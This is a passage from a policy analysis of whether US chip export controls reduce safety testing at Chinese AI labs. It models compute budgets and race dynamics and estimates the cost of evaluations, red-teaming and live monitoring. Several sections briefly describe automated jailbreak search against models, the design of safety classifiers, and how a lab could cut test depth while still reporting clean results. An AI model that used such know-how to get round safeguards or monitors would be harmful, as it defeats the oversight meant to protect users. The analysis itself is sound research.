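Chinese labs also have disadvantages that have little to do with chips. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The two American companies also have the revenue and investment to rent far more compute, and even without export controls MiniMax could hardly have matched Anthropic's spending in 2025. The controls account for an unknown part of the compute gap, and the compute gap accounts for an unknown part of the capability gap, so neither gap measures the effect of the controls.

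### Which labs are short, and of what

Judging by Corvino's national figures, China may have ample compute for inference but lack the high-end chips it needs to train the next generation of models. This is a reasonable summary for the country as a whole, but not for every lab.

Moonshot was clearly short of inference compute in the summer of 2026. The recommended set-up for Kimi K3 is at least 64 H20s, and demand soon exceeded what the company could serve, so it put new subscribers on a waiting list. Tom's Hardware noted that other companies could serve some of the users because K3 has open weights. Judging by the weights, Moonshot had enough good chips to train K3, but nobody has shown that it had enough for the experiments that accompany such a training run.

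Zhipu seems shorter of training compute. It is on the US export blacklist, the latest of its models to be examined shows traces of Hopper chips, and its co-founder Tang Jie has said that the gap with American AI may be widening. Inference is less of a burden for Zhipu than for its rivals because 73.7% of its 2025 revenue, according to Wu and colleagues, came from running models on its customers' own infrastructure, for which the customers have to obtain the chips. MiniMax earns most of its money from consumer apps and video generation, so it has to supply far more of the inference itself. Its M3 model shows traces of Blackwell chips, but its spending suggests it has few chips of any kind by American standards.

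DeepSeek's compute is harder to estimate. It apparently had several thousand Blackwell chips for V4, which is still few for a lab that competes with OpenAI. It also serves its many foreign users from Chinese hardware, and there is no good estimate of its spare capacity.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the most compute, including their own data centres, clusters abroad and some of the licensed H200s. Alibaba can also run inference on chips from its own subsidiary. All three need accelerators for other large parts of their business, such as recommending videos and products, and they stand to lose the most offshore training compute under the November rule. Alibaba and ByteDance also rent chips to the start-ups. If they run short, they will have to choose between their own models and the start-ups' models, so a rule about data centres in Malaysia could reduce the compute that labs such as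 Moonshot have in China.

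## What theory predicts when compute is short

A lab that is short of chips has to do less of something. Whether it does less safety testing depends on how much compute the testing takes, what the lab gains from it and what its rivals are doing. Two simple models help separate these influences. One describes a single lab dividing its budget, and the other describes several labs in a race.

### Dividing a compute budget

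The budget model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A lab has compute B, spends S on safety work and puts the rest into capability. Suppose that the value of each kind of work grows with the logarithm of the compute spent on it, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The lab then tries to maximise

a ln(B − S) + b ln(S),

where a and b are the weights it gives to capability and safety, and add up to 1. It does best when one more chip-hour would be worth the same in either use, which happens at

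S = bB.

If b is 0.05, the lab uses 5% of its compute for safety whether it has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Scarcity alone therefore reduces how much safety testing the lab does without changing its priorities.

The logarithm is a reasonable guess for how capability grows with spending, though for safety work it is mainly a convenient assumption. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates the pattern for capability with made-up figures, in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. But a lab cares about what those points are worth, and Amodei thinks the most capable models are worth so much that companies put every saving back into bigger ones.

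Now suppose that part of the testing has a fixed cost. To check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a small lab needs much the same set of tasks as a large one. Call the cost of this test suite F. A lab that runs it has B − F left for capability, so it gives up

ln(B) − ln(B − F) = ln(B/(B − F)).

With F = 0.2, the sacrifice looks like this for three labs:

| Budget B | Share of budget | Capability given up | Equivalent delay |
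|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.002 | half a day |
| 10 | 2% | 0.020 | 5 days |
| 5 | 4% | 0.041 | 11 days |

The last column uses Amodei's guess that technical progress makes a given budget about four times as effective each year. The poorest lab gives up eleven days, which is about twenty times as much as the richest but still not long.

A fixed compute requirement can also make a lab drop a test completely. If all three labs value the suite at 0.03 on the same scale, the labs with budgets of 100 and 10 will run it, and the one with a budget of 5 will not. The break-even budget is about 6.8, so a lab whose budget fell from 10 to 5 because of export controls would stop running the suite even though it cared about safety as much as before.

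### What the result depends on

These results depend on testing using a fixed amount of compute, whatever the lab's budget. But testers have to run the model itself, and large models use more compute per answer, while more capable models also need longer and harder tasks. If the test suite always uses 2% of the compute budget, every lab gives up 0.020, and testing no longer puts labs with less compute at a disadvantage. Actual testing falls somewhere between a fixed amount and a fixed share, and where it falls matters more than anything else in the model.

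The calculation also treats all chips as interchangeable. If a lab can test on chips that it wouldn't use for training, testing takes almost no compute away from training.

Scarcity can also shrink safety's share of compute even if there is no fixed test suite. Suppose a lab needs some minimum amount of capability compute, m, to have a product anyone wants. It will secure that first and spend a fraction b of the rest of its budget B on safety, which comes to b(B − m). With b = 0.05 and m = 4, safety gets 4.8% of a budget of 100, 3% of a budget of 10 and 1% of a budget of 5. This effect seems to matter most for start-ups, which have to stay close to the best models to attract users and investors, whereas ByteDance or Tencent could survive a mediocre model.

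Finally, this model treats safety testing as the lab's choice. Severe-risk testing is voluntary, but Chinese law requires content-safety testing.

A chip shortage could also lead a lab to release its weights. If it lacks the chips to serve its users, it can let other companies run the model, as happened to some extent with Moonshot's Kimi K3. This lowers the lab's inference bill but also loses it customers. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that companies that start with open weights often stop when they need to make a profit. A start-up can be short of both chips and money, which gives it reasons both to publish its weights and to withhold them.

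### A race between labs

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning.

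The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

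The answer depends on what the teams know about one another. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its lead over the runner-up, Δ, determines how safe it is. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average. It can also cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

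s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, the highest that leaves the runner-up no reason to undercut it. If the lead Δ is at least the enmity e, the leader can choose complete safety. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 allows safety of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows safety of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

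s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a limit of 1. With two teams and maximum enmity, a team with capability 1 chooses safety of 0.5 and a team with capability 0.5 chooses 0.25. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting safety mostly adds danger to a victory it would have had. A weak team wins so rarely that it has less to lose from taking risks.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They found this surprising, and it would mean that leaderboards and published benchmark scores carry a risk. Labs today are probably closest to the scenario in which every team's capability is public, because anyone can test a released model, although the best unreleased models stay secret.

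More teams usually mean more danger. At maximum enmity and µ = 1, the formulas give a risk of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five, whether capabilities are public or private. At µ = 10, where skill matters much more than corner-cutting, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10% to 22% if capabilities are public, but lowers it from 1.3% to 0.5% if they are private. The risk falls in the private case because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

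### Why the race model supports both sides

Chip controls lower the capability of Chinese labs. In the version of the model where capabilities are private, a weaker lab chooses less safety, so the controls make Chinese labs more reckless. In the version where capabilities are public, the controls widen the American lead, which lets the leader be more careful and leaves the follower with little to gain from skimping on safety. The same paper can therefore be cited for either conclusion, depending on what one assumes the labs know.

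The model fits Chinese labs especially poorly in assuming that a team that loses the race can do no harm, however careless it was. An AI model eight months behind the frontier may still help someone write malware, and if its weights are open, nobody can recall it. The private version's prediction that weak teams will be reckless is therefore more worrying in practice than in the model, where that recklessness rarely matters.

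Armstrong and colleagues also draw every team's capability from the same range and hold enmity constant. Export controls deliberately handicap one side, and they may increase enmity as well as the lead. In the public-information version of the model, the leader's safety is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), so controls make the leader safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. For example, if controls raise Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise e from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.33.

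Together, the two models suggest that few labs would skip tests to catch up with a distant leader. A lab with a fifth of its rival's compute is behind by ln(5), or about 1.6. Skipping the test suite in the earlier example would gain it 0.04, about 2.5% of the gap. But two Chinese start-ups of similar size may be planning launches in the same month, and eleven days could decide which gets the attention. On this reasoning, the pressure to skip tests comes mostly from a lab's closest competitors, which may well be in the same city.

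### The argument that controls buy time

Amodei has been the most prominent advocate of controls as a safety measure. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, each would rationally keep pushing ahead. He suggested that with a two-year lead, American companies might spend six months making their systems safe and still be in front. A country can get such a lead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by slowing its rival. Controls appealed to him because they slow the rival. He added that the plan might be futile.

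Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for competition with China, argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It says tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would gain commercially from these measures, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

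The weakness of this argument is that a lead over China doesn't reduce competition between American companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the labs might prefer to slow down, but none wants to do it alone. According to Fortune (2026), experts think that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a few weeks apart, each could be as hurried as before even with a two-year national lead.

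Amodei answers that one law can cover all American companies, but not both countries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he called for tighter chip controls along with mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and government power to block their release. By September he also wanted companies to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capability should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making models act as intended, could greatly reduce the danger.

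The case for controls therefore depends on politics. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump believed the United States was ahead but still opposed slowing down, because "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way will try to keep a larger lead, and may never use any of it for safety.

The American lead may also be too short to use for extra safety work. If it is about eight months, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4, six months of that work would leave two. Anthropic replies that the lead is short because Chinese labs smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models, all of which governments could stop. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China can retaliate against such measures by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and that American data centres depend on many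 Chinese components.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts the premise that a large American lead would produce safer outcomes. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that additional teams can reduce risk. This finding only weakly supports his point, because it concerns the number of teams when capabilities are private, not the size of the lead. When capabilities are public, the model supports Anthropic on the effect of a larger lead.

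Ding has a better argument about timing. He expects AI to take a decade or more to change national power, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In that time, controls may encourage China to build its own advanced chip industry, and the delay they cause now could come before it is most useful. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he thinks that is too late to matter because the critical period is between 2026 and 2030. Much of their disagreement about controls comes from their different timelines.

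### The argument that controls make Chinese labs less careful

The argument that export controls harm safety at Chinese labs combines three ideas. Testing has a fixed cost, a start-up needs a minimum amount of compute, and a weak team has an incentive to gamble. A lab that used to have chips to spare now has to choose between another experiment and another week of testing. It has a reason to choose the experiment, because users notice a better model at once and a missing test for bioweapons knowledge may never be discovered. Testimony from staff at Chinese labs would show whether they describe their choices this way.

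The best reply is that severe-risk testing takes little compute. If it takes 1% or 2% of a lab's compute, a lab that wanted to test could still do so after a large cut. A lab that doesn't test after a cut may not have tested before it either. Even a lab with plenty of chips can always find another experiment to run, so it too will be tempted to divert compute from safety.

Anthropic's paper points to weak safety practices at Chinese labs but doesn't establish their cause. The labs were short of chips and only months behind American ones, so either scarcity or a close race could explain what the paper describes. A lack of interest in safety or of legal pressure could too.

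Controls might also harm safety by undermining cooperation. Ding thinks tighter chip controls will make it harder to work with China on AI safety, especially if governments come to rely on "on-chip verification", in which the hardware helps show whether a country is keeping an agreement. He accepts that the benefits may outweigh this drawback but wants supporters of the controls to acknowledge it. alesziegler, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and favours easing the controls. The commenter argues that if superintelligence is close, the world needs an international pause, and that competition between the United States and China is plausibly the biggest obstacle to one.

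Chinese reactions lend some support to this. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed slowing down while keeping chips from China, the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. A request for joint restraint understandably sounds insincere when one side also wants a lead "as large as possible", a phrase NDTV quotes from Amodei's essay.

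Supporters of controls reply that China had little interest in safety talks anyway. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, American delegations had found little interest, and that only compelling evidence of danger would change that. Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The record so far doesn't clearly favour either side. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in 2024, after the controls began, and the Chinese account of the November 2026 summit included a promise of more cooperation. Controls evidently don't prevent talks, but they may limit what the talks achieve.

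### The argument that racing erodes oversight

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, objects to a wider belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. One of his examples is a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned of losing the race to China.

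He argues that the belief rests on three mistaken assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation severely slows companies, and that a country is safer if it races without safeguards. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he says companies report that well-designed rules make development smoother. On the third, he expects that rivals would obtain the same dangerous capabilities anyway and that there would be fewer safeguards everywhere.

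Abiri argues against deregulation, and someone can support both chip controls and strict safety law, as Amodei does. But Amodei's position still conflicts with Abiri's. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the argument against regulation, that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, was "absolutely correct", and he supports chip controls so that America can regulate without falling behind. Abiri thinks countries should regulate without waiting for a lead.

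His evidence that leads are short-lived also counts against a plan that depends on a lasting lead. Anthropic can answer that distillation and evasion caused much of the convergence. But if capabilities spread within months even under strict enforcement, controls won't provide the time Amodei wants, and only their bad effects may remain.

### Predictions that could tell the explanations apart

Three explanations for weak testing at Chinese labs lead to different expectations:

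| What to observe | Shortage of compute | Close competition | Law and company habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that do the least severe-risk testing | Those with the least compute | Those with the closest rivals, rich or poor | Those with no legal duty and little interest in it |
| What a lab cuts first | Tests that use the most chips | Tests that delay a launch the most | Whatever no law or internal rule protects |
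| After chips become scarcer | Less testing | No change unless rivals get closer | No change |
| After more chips arrive | Testing recovers | No recovery while the race stays close | No change |
| Publishing a safety framework | Unaffected, because it needs hardly any chips | Unlikely if it would tie the lab's hands before a launch | Depends on the country's rules and the lab's culture |

The last row is useful because outsiders can check it. Writing a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for takes staff time but almost no compute. If a lab has never published one, a chip shortage is unlikely to be the main reason.

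If chip shortages drive open releases, labs will publish weights when their servers are full and keep models closed when they have enough chips to serve everyone. If revenue matters more, labs will close their best models when they need paying customers, even if some of those customers have to wait for access.

The policy arguments also lead to predictions about governments and American labs. If controls give American labs more time for safety work, those labs should test for longer before release as their lead over China grows. If they rush because they compete with each other, a larger lead will not change how long they test. Abiri's argument implies that both governments will loosen safety rules, or at least fail to tighten them, as their rivalry intensifies.

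The effects of compute and competition on safety testing are hard to separate because chip controls change both. The controls make testing more expensive for a Chinese lab, but they may also put the American leaders so far ahead that hurrying is pointless. These effects could cancel out, so a lab could be affected by both and still test as much as before. The most informative comparison is between labs that face the same rivals and laws but have very different amounts of compute, such as Moonshot and Alibaba.

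## What safety testing costs

A chip shortage can reduce safety testing only if testing uses a significant share of a lab's chips. In the budget model, a test suite that needed a fixed amount of compute took the largest share of the poorest lab's budget, but that amount was invented. Published testing costs from outside testers, researchers and developers give a rough idea of the real amount.

Safety testing requires compute, specialist staff to build the tests and interpret the results, outside experts such as biologists for some tests, and time, during which the lab earns nothing from the model. Export controls directly affect only the compute. A lab that cannot legally buy Blackwell chips won't get any by saving on staff, experts or time.

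### Question sets

The simplest severe-risk tests ask a model written questions, for instance about handling viruses, and mark the answers. They cost very little to run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes 64,000 tokens as the usual allowance for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. A thousand questions that each used the full allowance would take 64 million tokens. That many tokens would cost about $27 at the output price listed for DeepSeek-V3.2 in *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, and $960 at the highest price listed there, $15 per million tokens.

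Good test questions are expensive to write. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, cost $2.9 million and the virology test VCT an estimated $0.4 million, according to METR (2026), an American non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents. Questions also become less useful as models improve. A low score helps to rule out a danger, but a high score doesn't show that a model could really help a beginner make a virus, so the lab needs a harder test or a different kind. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

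### Long agent tasks

In an agent test, the model works on a task with software tools, sometimes for hours. The bill depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the tokens per attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. AISI's full set has 96 such tasks, so five attempts at each would cost

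96 × 5 × $10 = $4,800.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model tries to break into and take over step by step. One of AISI's ranges has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Making a model cheaper to serve also makes it cheaper to test. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI used ten runs, which would cost $850 for Opus and $12 for DeepSeek. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI ran the Chinese models through other providers, so the true costs may differ.

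*Risky-Bench* involves about 1,000 shorter runs per model. It reports a cost of $50 each for DeepSeek-V3.2 and ByteDance's Doubao, $100 for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, $150 for Kimi-K2 and $500 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The listed prices and token counts imply $1,050 for Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, but even that is small. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, allows the model up to six H100s for eight hours per task, so one pass costs up to $840 in hardware. Labs use such tasks to judge whether a model could speed up AI development by itself.

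Nearly all these figures omit some costs. The costs reported in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, exclude servers, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing results. Staff time is probably the largest omission. Somebody has to read the logs to find out whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task, because it refused or because the software crashed.

Building new agent tests can be cheap if models do much of the work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of 150 tests of whether coding agents will do harmful things, cost $1,224 in model calls to build, or $8.16 per test, excluding salaries.

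### Attempts to break safeguards

Testers also try to talk a model out of its refusals, which is called red-teaming. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes software that does part of this work: it invents attack methods, tries them on a target model and keeps improving the ones that work. One search took five days on three graphics processors and cost $500 to $1,000. The open models it attacked had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a search against a flagship model would cost more.

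Human attackers are harder to replace. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports testing a new set of filters with 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. That is nearly two attempts a minute, so scripts probably made many of them. At a guessed rate of $100 an hour, the testers would have cost about $170,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports thousands of hours of human red-teaming on an earlier prototype. A lab short of chips could do this work as easily as one with plenty, provided it could find and pay the people.

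### Human trials

The most expensive test measures whether a model helps people do dangerous work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet. For eight weeks, the novices tried laboratory tasks like those needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. The models helped with some individual steps but did not significantly raise the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which surprised many experts.

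The trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. According to METR, the main barrier to running more trials is a shortage of talent, especially people who can organise such a study. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap, and several companies could share a trial.

Time is a bigger problem. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR therefore suggests separate trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests for each release in between. This assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. A Chinese lab can't do that once it has published a model's weights, so it would have to run the trial first. In AISI's tests, the best open models were four to seven months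 behind the closed ones on cyber skills, so an eight-week pause would lengthen a lab's lag considerably.

### One round of tests in chips

The table adds up the cost of a fairly thorough round of automated tests for one model, mostly at American prices. The numbers of questions, passes and searches are assumptions.

| Test | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-knowledge questions | 1,000 questions | $960 |
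| Cyber tasks | 480 attempts | $4,800 |
| Cyber range | 10 runs | $850 |
| Agent-safety suite | 1,000 runs | $1,050 |
| AI research tasks | 8 passes | $6,700 |
| Automated attacks on safeguards | 10 searches | $10,000 |
| Total | | about $24,400 |

A lab that publishes weights should repeat the round on a version without safeguards, which brings the total to about $50,000. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a conversion rate from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), that would pay for

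50,000 ÷ 2.50 = 20,000 H100-hours.

The 2,048-chip cluster DeepSeek used for V3 could run the safety tests in about ten hours. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, the tests would occupy the cluster for only about four days, or less if some ran on less powerful chips.

How long testing takes depends on how many chips the testers get. With 160 H100s they would need a little over five days, but with a single eight-chip server they would need more than a hundred. If a popular launch fills every server, testing could be slow even though it is cheap. This seems the most likely way for a chip shortage to interfere with pre-release tests.

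### Scott Alexander's estimate

The American blogger Scott Alexander asked what proposed safety laws in the United States would cost AI companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He raised the total to $25 million because large companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6, which was then still to come, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion:

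$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 1/1,000

$25 million ÷ $75 billion = 1/3,000

His headline figure of 0.1% is therefore the upper end. People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1%.

The $5 million for METR looks low today. METR lists 25 technical staff, whose salaries alone would come to $8.75 million at the roughly $350,000 that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers. But testing's share of the total depends much more on the cost of the model. Hugging Face's article describes leading models trained for $50 million to $100 million, which would make Alexander's testing budget 25% to 50% of the cost. That range probably covers little more than the final training run, while Alexander's figure for the model probably includes much of what a company spends on getting there. A year's testing budget is better compared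 with a year's spending on compute.

### The same sum for a Chinese lab

Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic's compute spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu gives only a ratio. For a figure in dollars, the clusters that Unemployment Labs linked to recent Chinese models are a better starting point. Their 2,900 to 4,300 Blackwells equal about 6,700 to 10,750 H100s, and using them for a whole year, at the same $2.50 an hour, would cost:

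6,700 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $147 million

10,750 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $235 million

This leaves room for the experiments that surround a training run, though not for a large customer service. For a smaller lab, a cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek V3 gives

2,048 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $45 million.

The testing budget should change too, because salaries are lower in China. At DeepSeek's junior pay of $100,000 to $200,000, a team the size of METR's technical staff would cost $2.5 million to $5 million a year. Ten rounds of automated tests for $0.5 million and a human trial for $1.9 million would bring the total to about $6 million. A minimal programme of five people and the same automated tests would cost about $1.25 million.

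| Yearly testing budget | Share of $45 million | Share of $147 million | Share of $235 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's $25 million | 56% | 17% | 11% |
| Full programme, $6 million | 13% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Minimal programme, $1.25 million | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Compute for the tests, $0.5 million | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The share therefore rises from 0.1% for a leading American company to roughly 1% to 4% for a leading Chinese lab, and much more for a small one. At American prices, Alexander's budget would be a serious burden for Chinese labs. The tenfold increase that lab staff suggested to him would not be feasible, since $250 million would exceed the larger lab's entire compute bill.

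However, most of the money in the full programme goes to people. The compute share is about 1% even for the small lab. A start-up short of cash might reasonably hesitate to spend $6 million, and export controls could add to that hesitation by making its chips more expensive. But a lab that is short of chips and not money has little reason to skip the automated tests.

### Are agent tests becoming too expensive?

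Testing may become more expensive, because newer models can make use of much longer attempts. McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to several hundred times the usual number of tokens and found that newer models gained more from the increase. In AISI's cyber tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success there rises by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern held, another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, would add another 25 percentage points, and an average attempt would cost about $250. The 480 cyber attempts in the table would then cost $120,000, or 48,000 H100-hours. DeepSeek's V3 cluster could supply that in about a day, so even this increase would take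 little time away from training.

Repeated runs also multiply the cost of testing. Hugging Face reports that a comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000 with one run each, and would cost $320,000 with eight, or about $36,000 per model. Testers can often cut a question set to a hundredth of its size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can cut agent tests only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. A severe-risk test has to show whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, so a shorter test that only preserves the ranking isn't enough.

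Some of the alarming cost figures are too high. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* traces a price of $12,500 for a 100-million-token attempt with Anthropic's Mythos Preview to a calculation that charged every token at the output rate. Agents mostly reread earlier text, which is billed as input at a fifth of that rate.

Researchers also disagree about whether costs are rising. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart to estimate what models cost per hour of human work they replace. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, compared with $40 at its most efficient. He concluded that costs were probably rising exponentially, though he suspected that the chart overstated OpenAI's prices. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replies that longer tasks do not cost more relative to human labour when models succeed at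 them. This is less reassuring for safety testers than for customers, because testers must also pay for failures, and models probably succeed mainly on the cheaper long tasks.

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier expects that each year thorough and timely tests of new abilities will cost perhaps millions of dollars, while the price of any given ability will fall 9-fold to 900-fold. A testing cost of millions a year is consistent with the full programme described above, and would strain a university far more than a lab with thousands of accelerators.

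A lab that saves compute on safety tests may get misleading results. Lowering the token limit from 50 million to 2.5 million cuts token use by up to 95%, and the lab can still announce that it tested the model and found no dangerous ability. A compute shortage could therefore make testing shallower even if the lab still runs every test.

### Free test suites and outside testers

A small lab doesn't have to build everything itself. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open set of cyber ranges from Nuwa, a safety lab that describes itself as "Eastern-rooted", and a lab that uses it doesn't have to pay to design the test networks. Hugging Face argues that sharing full results would save more, because companies, academics and auditors now pay separately to run the same tests.

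Outside testers can also take on some of the staff costs. METR relies mainly on donations and, according to its research page, takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free tokens. Its listed partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but no Chinese lab. AISI has tested DeepSeek and Zhipu models after release. This testing costs the developer nothing, but if the weights are open, it comes too late to change what was released.

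A lab using free test suites still needs people with the judgement to adapt the tools to its model, notice when a test is too easy and decide what result would stop a launch. That means paying a few salaries, and no export rule limits how many testers a Chinese lab can hire.

### Safety training and live monitoring

The compute needed for safety training and monitoring scales differently from the compute needed for tests. In safety training, the model answers risky requests, a judge scores the answers, and the lab adjusts the model's parameters. Doubling the number of parameters a model uses for each token roughly doubles the compute needed to train on the same number of examples. Safety training also needs the tightly linked chips that labs want for other training.

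Good public figures on how much compute safety training takes are hard to find, so this is only an illustration. Two to three months on the Blackwell clusters above comes to roughly 10 million to 24 million H100-hours. If safety training took 1% of that, it would use 100,000 to 240,000 H100-hours, the same amount as 5 to 12 rounds of tests. Researchers would need more to try different methods, and those experiments are easy to postpone when the cluster is full.

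Live monitoring grows with the number of users. A filter, itself usually a smaller AI model, reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of inference, Anthropic found. Its first full system of filters added 23.7%. A lab with full servers would have to turn away about a fifth of its traffic to make room for that:

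1 − 1/1.237 ≈ 19%.

At Moonshot, such a system would have made the waiting list for Kimi K3 even longer.

Anthropic has since cut the extra compute to about 1%. The new system first checks the internal calculations a model already performs for signs of a dangerous exchange, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more compute. A lab that used 10,000 H100s to serve customers would need 100 more with this design, compared with 2,370 with the old one. The new design would still use 876,000 H100-hours a year, as much as about 44 rounds of tests. A Chinese lab could copy the general idea from Anthropic's paper, but it would need engineers to build the system and red-teamers to check it.

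A lab can monitor its model only on servers it controls. When the weights are open, other companies that serve the model decide whether to monitor it, and people who run it themselves can leave out the filters.

### What a shortage could crowd out

Chip scarcity doesn't explain well why a lab would skip severe-risk question sets or standard agent tests, since these take only hours of compute. It better explains why a lab would keep test attempts short, repeat them few times and rush a check in the week of a launch. Competition is more of a threat to human trials, because they take weeks and a rival may release first.

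The argument that chip shortages crowd out safety work is strongest for work that needs compute all the time. A lab might postpone experiments on safety training to free its best chips, or choose weak monitoring so it can serve more customers. The effect should be largest at start-ups with popular products and servers at capacity. It should be smaller at a company such as Zhipu, whose customers run most of its models on their own machines, although Zhipu can't monitor those machines.

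## What people in Chinese labs say

The cost figures suggest that a lab short of chips could still run most safety tests. Staff should know whether their labs run these tests. Several people in Chinese AI have said that the chip shortage makes testing worse, and their remarks are the only evidence that directly links chips to safety work. Most of them are anonymous, and foreign visitors reported what they said.

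### What Graylin heard in Shanghai

The clearest version of the argument comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, an American organisation that works on relations with Asia, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote the part about the labs. He reports that several people told him American compute restrictions can undermine safety by leaving labs with fewer resources for testing. Several argued that if the United States really prioritised safety, it would let China have more compute, since labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners.

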